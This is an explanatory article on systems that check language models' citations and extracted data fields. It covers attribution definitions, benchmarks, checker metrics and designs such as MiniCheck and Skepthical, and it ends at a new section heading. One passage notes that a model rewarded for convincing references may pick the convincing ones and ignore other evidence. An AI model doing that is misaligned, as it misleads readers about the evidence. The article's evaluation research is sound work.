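# AI systems that check other AI systems' citations and extracted data

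## What a checker is asked to decide

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write answers with citations, and companies also use them to copy names, dates and amounts from documents into databases. The models make mistakes in both jobs. A cited page may not support the sentence that cites it, and a date in the database may differ from the one on the invoice. People rarely have time to reread everything, so developers often add a second system to look for such mistakes. The system that writes the text or fills in the record is the generator, and the one that tests the result is the checker. The checker may be another language model, a smaller model trained for the purpose, or an ordinary program.

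The simplest case is a sentence with a citation. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) uses the claim that George Harrison was 25 years old when his album *Wonderwall Music* came out. The claim cites a Wikipedia paragraph that gives Harrison's date of birth (25 February 1943) and the month of the album's release (November 1968). The checker receives both and has to decide whether the paragraph supports the claim. The paragraph does support it, but a reader has to calculate Harrison's age from the two dates because the paragraph doesn't state it.

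The other job is to check a record extracted from a document. *Real-Time Trustworthiness Scoring for LLM Structured Outputs and Data Extraction* (Goh and Mueller, 2026) gives the example of one line of text about a payment of $1,530.00 to Brightstone Manufacturing, for an invoice dated February 12, 2024. The generator has to fill in four fields. It gets the vendor and the currency right, but enters the amount as 1530.50 and the date as 2024-02-31. The checker gives each field a trust score between 0 and 1: 0.99 for the vendor, 0.98 for the currency, 0.16 for the amount and 0.03 for the date. The record as a whole scores 0.18. A calendar check would reject the date without reference to the document, because February 31 doesn't exist, but the amount looks normal, so finding that error requires comparing it with the document.

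### From fact verification to models that cite

The task is older than models that cite sources. It developed from textual entailment, in which a program receives two short texts and decides whether a person who accepted the first would conclude that the second is true. Many checkers contain an entailment model, which is trained to make this decision. *FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018) made the task harder by requiring the program to find the evidence itself. Annotators wrote 185,445 claims by extracting and altering facts from Wikipedia, then labelled each claim as supported, refuted or lacking enough information. The team's first system chose the right label for 50.91% of the test claims, but only 31.87% when it also had to produce the right evidence, so many of its correct labels were based on the wrong sentences. *FEVEROUS* (2021) extended the task from sentences to table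 cells.

Annotators for FEVER had to judge claims without using their own knowledge. For example, Thorne and colleagues advised them not to mark the claim that Shakira is Canadian as refuted by a sentence that describes her as a Colombian singer. Most people would call it refuted, but a person can hold both citizenships.

Generators then began to supply their own evidence. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) gave OpenAI's GPT-3 a text-only web browser and trained it to answer questions using passages it collected from web pages. The passages were mainly for the human raters, who could use them to judge an answer's accuracy without repeating the research. At DeepMind, Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022), in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, built GopherCite, which attaches a quotation to each answer. While the model is quoting, the software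 lets it produce only text that appears word for word in the source. This guarantees that the quotation is real, but a person still has to judge whether it supports the answer. Raters found the best versions' answers both plausible and supported for 80% of short factual questions and 67% of questions that called for an explanation. The team also trained a smaller model, in effect a checker, on 33,242 pairs of rated answers to predict the raters' judgement, and used it to pick the best of up to 64 candidate answers.

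Cao and Wang (2024), in *Verifiable Generation with Subsentence-Level Fine-Grained Citations*, recount that more capable models could soon cite sources when given only written instructions, without special training, usually with one or more citations per sentence. They object that readers must then guess which part of the sentence a source covers. In a random sample of 100,000 Wikipedia articles, 85% had citations attached to parts of sentences. A sentence with two facts and one citation may be only half supported, so a checker that must return a single verdict needs instructions for that case.

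### The "according to" test

Much of the later work on whether a passage supports a sentence, including Cao and Wang's, relies on the definition that Rashkin and colleagues gave in 2021, called Attributable to Identified Sources (AIS). A sentence *s* is attributable to *P*, the passages that the generator supplies with it, if a generic hearer would affirm, with a chosen level of confidence, the statement "According to *P*, *s*". The test is whether an ordinary reader would accept the statement, so it does not require a proof. The definition also works for the invoice, since a reader of it would reject the statement "According to this invoice, the total is $1,530.50".

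The test needs an *s* that can be understood by itself. Rashkin and colleagues call this a standalone proposition, a declarative sentence that a reader can interpret once they know when it was spoken. "George Harrison died over 15 years ago" qualifies because only that date is missing. "He was 25 years old" does not, because the reader can't tell who "he" is. "George Harrison was 25 years old" also fails, because he was 25 for only one year of his life and the sentence doesn't specify the time it refers to.

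In conversation, people and models often produce sentences that are incomplete on their own. Rashkin and colleagues give the example of a user who asks for Harrison's first solo album, is told it was *Wonderwall Music*, and then asks how old he was when it was released. The system replies "he was 25 years old". The reply is clear in the conversation, but on its own it could be about any man, so nobody could judge whether the Wikipedia paragraph supports it. Somebody must first rewrite it as a full sentence that includes Harrison, his age and the album. Linguists call this rewriting an explicature, a paraphrase that has the same truth conditions but needs no earlier text. The full definition of AIS therefore has four conditions: the system supplies *P*; the sentence is interpretable in its context; its explicature is a standalone proposition; and the explicature, not the original wording,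 passes the "according to" test. If the system replied "the band was The Beatles" when no band had been mentioned, the reply would not be interpretable, so it would fail without anyone opening the source.

Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, gathered statements from 14 fact-checking datasets and asked a language model to judge, from the statement alone, whether anyone could verify it. They discarded about 42% of the examples as ambiguous or unverifiable. One was "This is not considered overpopulation", with nothing to show what "this" referred to. A checker that receives a report one sentence at a time will get many such statements, so it needs either the surrounding text or an earlier step that rewrites each sentence to make sense on its own.

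Rashkin and colleagues also tested the definition with human annotators. Annotators first saw the output without its source and said whether they could understand it. They then saw the source and said whether it supported all of the output. The order mattered because readers who can see the source tend to use it to fill gaps in an unclear sentence. Misleading wording, missing context or a slightly altered detail all counted as failure. Across four datasets, pairs of annotators gave the same answer on attribution in 88 to 92% of cases. Agreement with two of the paper's authors, who judged a small sample more slowly, was lower, at 78% on one dataset and 86% on another. The authors were stricter. For instance, they objected to an answer about John Mayer's charity because the passage on its founding called him only "mayer". Careful readers thus mostly agree on whether a source supports an output,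 and a checker can be no more exact than the human judgements that define its task.

Whether a source supports a claim can depend partly on the reader's background knowledge. For example, a source may list running times of 178, 179 and 201 minutes for three films. The claim that the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy lasts 558 minutes follows by addition, but only if the reader knows that these three films make up the trilogy.

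### Existence, support, truth and provenance

A reader who follows a citation may want to know whether the source exists, whether it supports the claim, whether the claim is true, or whether the generator took the claim from that source. Discussions of "hallucinated citations" often conflate these questions, and a checker built to answer one can be useless for another.

A checker may be asked whether a cited work exists, which it can usually settle by searching databases, without reading the work. *CiteAudit* (2026) defines a hallucinated citation as a plausible-looking reference for which no authoritative scholarly source matches all the essential details, such as title, authors and year. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) cites an audit that found fabricated citations in 53 of the 4,841 papers accepted after peer review at the NeurIPS 2025 machine-learning conference.

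But a real source may have nothing to do with the claim, and a check for existence would still accept it. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) tested three language models on open biomedical questions and found that, for all but one model, nearly all citations existed. Of the 4,649 real citations, 37.4% supported the claim, 46.7% supported it in part, and 15.9% did not support it at all. A second judging model put that last share at 10.6%, which suggests how imprecise such figures are. *MagTrace* (2026), on the magnetic order of materials, found a similar problem in a model that answered from memory. Of its 122 citations to real papers with a readable abstract, 21 (17%) were to papers whose abstract contradicted the claim. The rate was 5% for a model that ran a single search first.

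*How Are Citations Wrong?* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) sorts the ways a source can fail to support a citing sentence into nine categories. Some are simple mistakes, such as writing that 50% of participants reported side effects when the figure in the source is 30%, or reversing a finding. Others require the checker to understand the scope of a finding. For example, the citing sentence may extend a result about Twitter to all social media, or the source may support one half of the sentence and not address the other. The eight language models tested had the most trouble with these scope errors. Human authors also make citation errors. Liu and colleagues cite a 2015 systematic review of medical papers that found errors in 25.4% of quotations and major errors in 11.9%.

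AIS deliberately does not measure whether a statement is true. Menick and colleagues showed how much support and truth can differ when they tested GopherCite on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common misconceptions. When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, the model answered "wings" and quoted the company's slogan. When asked what firemen do to houses containing controversial books, it answered that they burn them and quoted a passage about the novel *Fahrenheit 451*. Raters judged 59.3% of its answers to be plausible and supported by their quotations, but only 22.2% of the same answers were truthful and informative when judged without the quotations, against the dataset's reference answers. The gap is so wide partly because the questions were chosen to draw out false answers, and partly because no web page denies that Red Bull makes wings grow, so there is nothing to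 quote in support of a true answer. A true statement can also fail the test of support, as when a sentence about Harrison's age cites a paragraph about his film company. Extracted data is judged the same way, so a generator that copies a wrong total from an invoice has done its job correctly.

Readers want to know whether a claim is true, but Nakano and colleagues give a practical reason to check whether the cited source supports it instead. Claims can be technical, subjective or vague, and judging whether they are true may take expert research. Judging whether a given passage supports them is much easier, and raters can follow a written procedure that they all apply in the same way. Nakano and colleagues also recognized the drawbacks. A model rewarded for convincing references has a reason to pick the convincing ones and ignore the rest of the evidence, and citations make an answer look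 more authoritative whether or not it deserves it. A verdict of "supported" also doesn't show that the source is reliable, which someone else has to check.

The last question is whether the model used the document it cites. A model may answer from memory and add a citation that happens to fit, as *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) points out. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) calls a citation faithful only if the document supports the claim and the model relied on it.

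### Measuring a checker

In most tests, the checker labels each claim as supported or unsupported, and contradicted claims count as unsupported. Suppose a generator has written 1,000 cited sentences, of which 50 are unsupported. A checker with a recall of 60% flags 60% of the unsupported sentences, so it catches 30 and misses 20. If its false positive rate is 10%, it also wrongly flags 10% of the 950 supported sentences, which is 95.

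| | Flagged | Accepted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported sentences | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Supported sentences | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |

The checker catches 30 of the 50 unsupported sentences and wrongly flags 95 of the 950 supported ones, or 10%. Its precision, the share of flags that are right, is 30 out of 125, or 24%. Of the 875 sentences it accepts, 20 are unsupported, or 2.3%, down from 5% before the check. Whether the checker is useful depends on what happens to the flags. A person who reviews all 125 flagged sentences reads an eighth of the report and finds three fifths of its errors. A program that deletes them all removes 95 supported sentences along with the 30 unsupported ones.

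Plain accuracy does not show any of this. The checker judges 885 of 1,000 sentences correctly, while a useless checker that accepts everything judges 950 correctly. Researchers therefore often report macro F1, as Seo and colleagues do. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is low if either is low. Macro F1 averages the F1 for unsupported sentences and the F1 for supported ones, so the rare label counts as much as the common one. The checker in the example scores 0.64 and the useless one scores 0.49.

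Precision depends on how common errors are, but recall and the false positive rate do not. If *p* is the share of unsupported sentences, *r* is recall and *f* is the false positive rate, precision equals *pr* / (*pr* + (1 − *p*)*f*). The checker above would have a precision of 86% at *p* = 0.5, which is roughly the share in many test sets, including Seo and colleagues'. If 16% of the sentences were unsupported, close to the share of wrong papers in OpenBioRQ, precision would be 53%. The user would be worse off than in the example above despite the higher precision, because more of the accepted sentences, 7.8%, would be unsupported.

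Kim and colleagues calculated how often a checker's flags would be right when screening reference lists for invented entries, if 2% of references were fabricated, a share they considered realistic. The best checkers would find one real fabrication for every 6 to 10 flags, and those that flag most readily would find fewer than one for every 35. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had a recall of 47.6% and a false positive rate of 5.0%. These rates imply that about 92% of its flags were right on the main test set, where more than half of the entries were fabricated, but that only 16% would be right if 2% were fabricated. The results are for checking whether a reference exists, and newer models may well have better rates. The same arithmetic applies to checking whether a source supports a claim, so the work a checker creates depends more on its false positive rate than on its recall.

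A checker that returns a trust score needs a cut-off below which it flags a sentence. Raising the cut-off increases recall but also causes more false alarms. AUROC, the area under the curve that plots recall against the false positive rate as the cut-off moves, allows checkers to be compared without choosing a cut-off. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen supported sentence gets a higher score than a randomly chosen unsupported one, so a perfect ranking gives 1 and a random ranking gives 0.5 on average. In *Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?*, Ding, Nannapaneni and De la Cruz Weinstein (2026) measured an AUROC of 0.90 for an entailment model on a dataset of short answers and 0.53 on one of long answers, so a single AUROC describes a checker's performance on only one kind of text. Like recall, AUROC also does not reflect how rare errors are.

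### Four views on relying on checkers

People who build and study these systems disagree about how far to rely on a checker's verdict. Some hold that a second model can do the checking, because comparing one sentence with one passage is easier than writing the report, and a model can do it for every sentence. Others want to use code wherever possible, since a program that looks up a quotation in the source, or tests whether a date exists, gives the same answer every time and takes very little compute. A more cautious group uses checkers only to direct human review. Goh and Mueller, for example, describe teams that handle the least trustworthy 1 to 5% of cases by hand and automate the rest. The sceptics reply that models checking models share each other's errors. If the generator and checker learned from much the same text, they are likely to miss the same false claims, and a third model may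 also miss the 20 sentences missed in the example above.

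## The case for a model that checks each sentence against its source

The first argument for a second model is that its task is smaller. To write a cited answer, a generator has to find the relevant passages among many, combine them and attach the right citation to each sentence, often in one attempt. A checker only has to compare one claim with one passage at a time, and it can do this for every sentence.

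Hsu, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue in *CaLM* that seeing less may even be an advantage. Large models tend to answer partly from memory, while smaller ones depend more on the documents they are given. The team tested models from four families on sets of five documents that contained about 27%, 56% or 78% of the correct answers. As that share rose, the smaller models in a family usually improved proportionally more than the largest one. The team's system therefore has a small model answer the user's question again, using only the documents that the large model cited. If the two answers agree, the system accepts the large model's answer. If not, it keeps the parts that agree and gives the large model more documents. This improved results on three question-answering datasets by 1.5 to 7 percentage points on average. But the system measures agreement by the word pairs that the answers share,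 so two answers that differ only in a date could still count as agreeing. A sentence checker avoids that problem by testing each claim directly.

Checking with a model is also cheaper than checking by hand. Rashkin and colleagues needed five annotators for each example. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, paid freelancers about $4 to check one short biography, and estimated that checking 6,500 of them would cost $26,000. By contrast, the best small checker in *MiniCheck* (2024) checked a test set of 13,000 claims for 24 cents of computing.

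A typical sentence checker splits the text into sentences, rewrites each one so that it makes sense on its own, and breaks it into atomic facts, which are short statements that each contain one piece of information. It then fetches the cited text, scores how well it supports each fact, compares the score with a threshold, and combines the results into a verdict. Many systems skip some of these steps. Each step can introduce errors, and a checker that scores support perfectly will still give wrong verdicts if an earlier step has changed the claim.

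### Preparing the claims

Splitting text into sentences is easy, but some sentences, such as "I'm happy to help", contain nothing to check, and others mix facts with opinion. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) describes Claimify, a Microsoft Research system in which a language model first removes anything unverifiable. Given "The iconic American flag has 50 stars and 13 stripes", a good extractor drops "iconic" and keeps both numbers. A poor one might produce "The American flag has numerous stars and stripes", which a source could support even if the original numbers were wrong. People also find it hard to identify sentences that contain factual claims. Three annotators labelled 6,490 sentences for the study, and their agreement rose from 0.44 to 0.72 with practice, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

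The next step is to rewrite each sentence so that it can stand alone, which requires the checker to know what the sentence means. Metropolitansky and Larson give the example "AI has advanced renewable energy and sustainable agriculture at Company A and Company B", which could mean that both companies made both kinds of progress, or that each made one. Claimify gives a language model the sentence, the user's question and the neighbouring sentences, and asks it whether a group of readers would probably agree on one reading. If the context shows that Company A builds solar panels and Company B reduces farms' water use, readers would probably agree, and the model rewrites the sentence to match. If the context shows only that both companies are "environmental pioneers", readers probably would not agree. Claimify then labels the sentence "Cannot be disambiguated" and extracts nothing from it, even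 if other parts are clear.

This rule prevents the checker from testing a claim the writer never made, but it also leaves the sentence unchecked, so users need to see it marked as unchecked, not as correct. The share of such sentences was 2.4% with DeepSeek-V3, 3.2% with GPT-4o and 5.4% with Mistral Large, so what counts as ambiguous depends partly on the model. When Claimify fills in missing context, it puts the added words in square brackets, because an inference is less reliable than something the text states.

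A rewrite that leaves out too much can produce the right verdict for the wrong reason. For example, the original sentence may describe Miller as the architect of Donald Trump's immigration policies, while the extracted claim is only "Miller has been described as an architect". A checker that searches for evidence may find a man named John Miller who designs buildings, and report the claim as supported. This is mostly a danger for checkers that search for their own evidence, because when a citation fixes the source, the source often makes clear who or what a sentence is about. *MiniCheck* tested this by having GPT-4 rewrite claims from seven datasets to stand alone. The rewriting changed between 11% and 57% of the claims in each dataset, but GPT-4's average accuracy as a checker stayed the same, and the best small model's fell by 0.6 points.

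Breaking sentences into atomic facts is meant to stop a checker from accepting a sentence because most of it is right. One summary in *MiniCheck* says that some airlines consider weather and labor problems beyond their control, "but experts disagree". This breaks into four facts: the airlines' view of the weather, their view of labor problems, and the experts' disagreement on each. In the source interview, the expert accepts the airlines' excuse about the weather and rejects the one about labor, so only the claim that experts disagree about the weather is unsupported. Min and colleagues found that sentences by the 2022 version of ChatGPT contained 4.4 facts on average, and that 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts.

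How far to divide a sentence is less clear. Metropolitansky and Larson point out that "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban" divides into one claim per state, but the claim about California could be divided further, down to "California exists". In the *MiniCheck* tests, decomposition did little to improve accuracy. It raised GPT-4's average by 0.3 points, lowered the best small model's by 1.4, and changed other checkers' averages by between −3.3 and +1.2. It also multiplied the cost by two to four. One likely reason for the weak results is that false alarms accumulate. If a checker wrongly rejects 5% of supported facts, and its mistakes are independent, it will reject 19% of fully supported sentences that contain four facts. Decomposition still shows the user which part of a sentence failed, and it can help a checker that has to search for evidence on each fact.

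### From the cited location to a verdict

The checker needs the text that the claim cites. A short passage may omit the year or definition that gives a statement its meaning, while a long one adds irrelevant material. If the citation gives the wrong page, the checker may fetch text on the same topic that doesn't contain the claim. Precise locations take little space to store. *LAQuer* (2025) calculates that recording the exact character positions of each sentence's sources takes about 2 kilobytes per answer, 700 bytes more than less exact citations need.

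If the generator gives no citations, the checker has to choose the sources itself, which is harder. In Wojtasik, Dolega and Piasecki's *CiteVerifier* (2025), GPT-4o picked exactly the right documents from a list of ten for 81% of sentences. Given the same lists, none of the four other models did so for more than half of the sentences.

Many systems have scored claims with TRUE, an entailment model released in 2022. It has 11 billion parameters and was trained on six collections of text pairs, including FEVER. TRUE takes the passage as a "premise" and the claim as a "hypothesis", and outputs "1" if the claim follows from the passage. *Attributed Question Answering* (2022) used the probability that the model assigned to "1" as a score from 0 to 1, and accepted claims that scored 0.5 or above.

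That threshold is a convention. A user with labelled examples could look for a better one, but *MiniCheck* reports that most checkers return scores near the two ends of their range. Small changes to the threshold therefore have little effect, and users of these checkers have limited room to trade false alarms against missed errors.

Finally, the checker has to combine its scores. Gao, Dai and colleagues (2022), in *RARR*, a system that searches for evidence after a model has written its answer and then corrects the answer, introduced a widely used formula. It approximates the human ratings of attribution that Rashkin and colleagues had defined:

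automated AIS = average over sentences *s* of [the highest NLI(*e*, *s*) over all evidence snippets *e*]

NLI(*e*, *s*) is the entailment model's probability that snippet *e* supports sentence *s*. The program rewrites each sentence to stand alone, scores it against every snippet and keeps the best score. It then averages these scores across the answer. For example, a three-sentence answer with best scores of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.10 gets 0.65. The average is useful for comparing two generators, but a reader of this answer needs to know that its third sentence is unsupported.

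Taking the highest score also assumes that one snippet can support the whole sentence. *CiteVerifier* gives a counterexample, a sentence that says Liuzhou had more inhabitants than Liaoyang in 2010 and includes both figures. One document has Liuzhou's population and another has Liaoyang's. Neither supports the comparison alone, so both should get low scores, although a person who read both would accept the sentence. *MiniCheck* makes the same assumption, but its datasets contained no claims that needed more than one document.

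### Citation recall and precision in ALCE

In *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023) joined all the passages that a sentence cites before checking the sentence against them. Their benchmark, ALCE, made this kind of checking a standard way to compare generators. It grades a generator's citations on citation recall and citation precision, which are different from the recall and precision of a checker.

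Let φ(*P*, *s*) be 1 if TRUE finds that the passages *P* together support sentence *s*, and 0 otherwise. For a sentence *s* with a set of citations *C*:

- Citation recall is 1 if the sentence has at least one citation and φ(*C*, *s*) = 1. Otherwise it is 0.
- A citation *c* is irrelevant if φ(*c*, *s*) = 0 and the other citations still support the sentence without it. Citation precision is 1 for each citation that is not irrelevant, provided the sentence has a citation recall of 1. Otherwise it is 0.

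ALCE averages recall over the sentences of an answer and precision over its citations. Suppose the sentence about Liuzhou and Liaoyang cites the two documents that give their populations. Together they support the sentence, so its recall is 1. Each citation gets a precision of 1 because removing it would leave the sentence without full support. If the sentence also cited a document about the river near Liuzhou, that citation would get a precision of 0. If the sentence cited only the document on Liuzhou's population, both recall and precision would be 0.

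ALCE's verdicts on citation recall matched human annotators' judgments for 85.1% of sentences. It flagged 82.3% of the insufficiently supported sentences, and 84.2% of its flags were right. These figures imply that about 45% of the sentences were unsupported and that ALCE wrongly flagged about 13% of the supported ones. At the same error rates, only about one flag in four would be right if 5% of sentences were unsupported. The verdicts were still good enough for ALCE's purpose, which was to rank generators. Such ranking was needed at the time because, on questions that asked for explanations, about half of the output of ChatGPT and GPT-4 lacked full support from the cited passages.

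TRUE remained in use for years. *Attribute First, then Generate* (2024) compared it with TrueTeacher, a later model meant to improve on it, and found that TRUE's verdicts matched human judgement better. *LAQuer* still used it in 2025.

### FActScore

FActScore, also from 2023, counts facts instead of sentences. Min and colleagues define the score of a response *y* as the share of its atomic facts that a chosen knowledge source *C* supports:

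*f*(*y*) = (number of atomic facts in *y* that *C* supports) / (number of atomic facts in *y*)

A model's FActScore is the average share of facts in its responses that the source supports, taken over the prompts it answers. A biography with nine correct facts and one false one gets 0.9, whereas a test that required every fact to be right would give it 0. The source in the study was Wikipedia, regardless of what the generator had cited, so FActScore measures agreement with a reference work and does not check citations.

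Annotators checked biographies of 183 people one atomic fact at a time. A model had proposed the facts, and other annotators had corrected them. InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3% and PerplexityAI, which could search the web, 71.5%. These systems are long out of date, but the method spread. *OpenFActScore* (2025) also extracts the facts and then validates them.

The definition assumes that nobody would dispute whether the source supports a fact, that all facts matter equally, and that the source doesn't contradict itself. Biographies and Wikipedia mostly satisfy these assumptions, although Min and colleagues found a Wikipedia article that credited the film-maker Sajid Nadiadwala with one award for *Kick* in a table and several in the text. Equal weighting is a bigger problem in a report where one wrong dose or amount matters more than ten correct background details.

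Min and colleagues also built an automatic version, which retrieves passages from Wikipedia and has a language model judge each fact. Its estimates of FActScore were within 2% of the human ones. Facts it wrongly accepts and facts it wrongly rejects cancel out in the total, so this does not mean that 98% of its verdicts were right. A checker can estimate a generator's overall accuracy well and still be unreliable about any one sentence.

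### The objection about partial support

Entailment models are trained to detect whether a text supports a whole statement. Critics object that citations often support only part of one. Gao, Yen and colleagues acknowledged this weakness in ALCE. Suppose the sentence about the two Chinese cities cites one document with both populations and another with only Liuzhou's. The second document supports half of the sentence, and a reader might welcome it as confirmation. But it can't support the whole sentence by itself, and the first document is sufficient without it, so ALCE marks it as irrelevant. Human annotators counted partial support as relevant, and about a third of the citations that ALCE marked as irrelevant were false alarms. At the time, the team knew of no model that could recognize partial support, and ChatGPT did poorly when they tried it.

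Wojtasik and colleagues measured the effect on 100 correct answers and 100 altered ones, most of which needed two documents. When TRUE received the cited documents together, it accepted 92% of the pairs that it should have accepted. When it received each document separately and only had to detect whether the document contributed to the answer, it accepted 39%. The 92% figure is probably too high, because the team had used TRUE to filter the correct answers before checking them by hand.

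Defenders of entailment models can reply that TRUE is applying the definition correctly. Under the "according to" test, a source that covers half of a sentence does not support the sentence, and a checker that accepted it would miss that the other half is unsupported. On this view, one remedy is to show the model all the cited passages at once, as ALCE does for citation recall. Another is to split the sentence into atomic facts, since a statement with one piece of information leaves little room for partial support. Min and colleagues preferred atomic facts to a "partially supported" label because people disagree about what partial support means.

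Other researchers would use a different model. In the test with separate documents, a general language model, Command R+, accepted 96% of the documents that contributed to an answer and rejected 81% of the others. Wojtasik and colleagues also trained a small model, CiteVerifier (355 million parameters), on 30,000 pairs of documents and sentences. A third of the pairs were correct, a third had an irrelevant document, and a third had a sentence with an altered detail. CiteVerifier accepted 80% of the contributing documents and rejected 86% of the others.

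A checker that accepts partial evidence may also accept an answer when the rest of the evidence is missing. Llama 3 8B, a small general model, also did well with separate documents, accepting 88% of the contributing ones. But when it judged whether the cited documents together supported the whole answer, it rejected only 55% of the cases it should have rejected, against 80% for TRUE. A developer therefore has to decide whether the checker should test that a citation is useful or that a sentence is fully supported, and choose the model accordingly.

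The model can also use more than two labels. *On Synthesizing Data for Context Attribution in Question Answering* (2025) describes AttrScore, a 2023 method that distinguishes claims the source contradicts from claims that go beyond what the source says. A reviewer can then see whether to correct the sentence or look for a better source.

### MiniCheck

By 2024, developers could use small entailment models, which were cheap but often wrong, or pay much more for the greater accuracy of large language models. The cost mattered because each biography in FActScore contains 26 to 41 facts, so checking every fact against five documents takes 130 to 205 comparisons per biography. *MiniCheck* aimed to give a small model the accuracy of GPT-4.

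The paper attributed the small models' errors to their training data. Ordinary entailment datasets rarely contain a claim with several facts, each of which depends on several sentences of a document. Real examples with human labels were scarce, and researchers needed most of them for testing, so the team used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to create new examples in two ways.

The first method creates documents for a claim that a person wrote. GPT-3.5 breaks the claim into atomic facts. For each fact, GPT-4 writes two sentences that support the fact only in combination. Suppose the fact is that a town's bridge is older than its station. One sentence could say that the bridge opened in 1894, and the other that the station opened in 1912. GPT-4 then writes a document that supports the claim by paraphrasing all the sentence pairs, without stating the conclusions.

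To make an unsupported example, GPT-4 writes the document again with one sentence of one pair left out. If the date of the station is missing, nobody can tell which is older. The new document still discusses the same town, bridge and station in almost all the same words, so a model that relies on topic or vocabulary will accept the claim. To get the example right, a model has to notice that a piece of the argument is missing. An unsupported example that closely resembles a supported one is called a hard negative. Another part of the document might happen to supply the missing information, so the team kept an example only if GPT-4 confirmed that the fact no longer followed from the remaining sentence and the claim's other facts.

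The team also merged the atomic facts into shorter claims and paired them with the same documents. The document without the station's date supports a claim that leaves out the comparison but not one that includes it. A model therefore cannot learn to always reject certain documents or claims, and has to compare each claim with its document.

The second method starts from documents that people wrote, which are more like those a checker will process in use. The program cuts a document into three parts, and GPT-4 summarizes each part in one sentence. The team assumed that these summaries were correct, because models rarely make mistakes with such short texts. The program then deletes the sentences of a part one at a time and tests which facts in the summary still follow from the remaining text. It also tests each summary against the other two parts, which may repeat some of its information in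 different words.

The two methods produced 14,000 examples. The team added 21,000 more from ANLI, an existing entailment dataset, choosing examples that earlier models had got wrong. They trained three small models, two of them on all 35,000 examples. The best, MiniCheck-FT5, has 770 million parameters.

For testing, they combined ten existing datasets into a benchmark called LLM-AggreFact. It contains summaries, answers to questions and Wikipedia sentences, with human labels for whether a document supports each claim. The benchmark uses balanced accuracy, which averages the share of unsupported claims that a checker flags and the share of supported claims that it accepts. Random guessing scores 50%.

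| Checker | Parameters | Balanced accuracy | Cost for 13,000 claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRUE | 11 billion | 61.0% | $7.39 |
| AlignScore, the best earlier small checker | 355 million | 70.4% | $0.20 |
| MiniCheck-FT5 | 770 million | 74.7% | $0.24 |
| Claude 3 Opus | not public | 74.1% | $165 |
| GPT-4 | not public | 75.3% | $107 |

MiniCheck-FT5 came within a point of GPT-4 at less than 1/400 of the cost. TRUE, which has 14 times as many parameters, scored far lower, so the choice of training examples mattered more than size. This strongly supports the builders' claim that checking is a smaller task than writing, since nobody would expect a model of this size to write the reports.

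MiniCheck matched GPT-4, but it was still not reliable. A balanced accuracy of 75% could mean that a checker catches 75% of unsupported sentences and wrongly flags 25% of supported ones. Among 1,000 sentences, 50 of them unsupported, it would catch about 38 and wrongly flag about 238. On ExpertQA, a dataset of specialists' questions, no checker in the study scored above 60%. The human labels may explain part of the shortfall, since Seo and colleagues found many statements in fact-checking datasets too ambiguous to judge. MiniCheck also outputs only a score, so a user who wants to know which part of a sentence failed has to break it into facts and check each one.

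The comparison with GPT-4 is now mainly of historical interest. The large models in the table are several generations old, and prices and abilities have changed since. Developers who can afford it now use general models that reason before answering, and give them the entire source instead of a short passage.

### A multi-stage checker in 2026

Skepthical, a system that reviews scientific papers, works this way. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, describe its citation module, which divides the work among several models:

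1. GPT-5.1 reads the paper and picks out the most important factual statements that rely on a reference. It takes one for every 10,000 characters, up to ten.
2. GPT-4.1 copies the paper's reference list, and GPT-5 mini matches each citation to an entry in the list and to a paper in the arXiv preprint archive. The program downloads these papers.
3. Gemini 2.5 Pro, set to a high level of reasoning, receives one statement and the full cited paper, with instructions to use nothing else. It returns one of five verdicts: supported, weakly supported, partially supported, contradicted or unrelated.
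4. GPT-5.1 looks through the paper again, with the first verdicts in view, and picks up to three more statements that seem suspicious. Gemini checks these too.

The five verdicts avoid the forced choice that was a problem in ALCE. A reviewer can treat a contradicted statement as urgent and a partially supported one as a request for another reference. The line between "weakly" and "partially" supported may be hard to draw consistently, which was Min and colleagues' objection to such labels. The design also does not check every sentence. To limit cost, the developers gave a paper of 60,000 characters six checks in the first pass and at most three in the second. This method also cannot check a cited work that is not in the archive.

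To test Skepthical, Zubeldia and colleagues inserted errors into 15 recent astrophysics papers and 15 machine-learning papers, including 45 citation errors in each field. The citation errors ranged from slightly changing a number from the cited work to reversing its conclusion. In astrophysics, Skepthical found 46.7% of them, while none of the eleven other systems found more than 26.7%. One of those systems, the coding agent Claude Code, had detailed instructions and access to the same archive, but never downloaded a cited paper. This supports making the comparison with the source a compulsory step rather than leaving it to the model that writes the review.

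In machine learning, Skepthical found 53.3% of the 45 errors, about the same as three other systems that did not necessarily open the sources and found between 57.8% and 60.0%. Zubeldia and colleagues attribute the similar results partly to the kind of errors involved. General knowledge of the field was enough to detect 14 of the machine-learning errors, such as a well-known method credited to the wrong paper, but only 4 of the 45 in astrophysics. The models also seemed to know the machine-learning literature better. Reading the source therefore helps most with specialized or unfamiliar material, where a human reader is also least likely to notice a mistake.

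Even with full papers and a strong model, Skepthical missed about half of the citation errors in both astrophysics and machine learning. It is unclear how many of these misses were wrong verdicts, because the module may never have selected the sentence or obtained the cited paper. On copies of the papers without inserted errors, a panel of models and programs judged only 2.8% of its flags in astrophysics and 4.0% in machine learning to be clearly false. These figures include its flags on mathematics, numbers and general problems. They are shares of all flags rather than of all correct sentences, so they cannot be compared directly with the false positive rates of other checkers.

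## The case for a model that checks each extracted field

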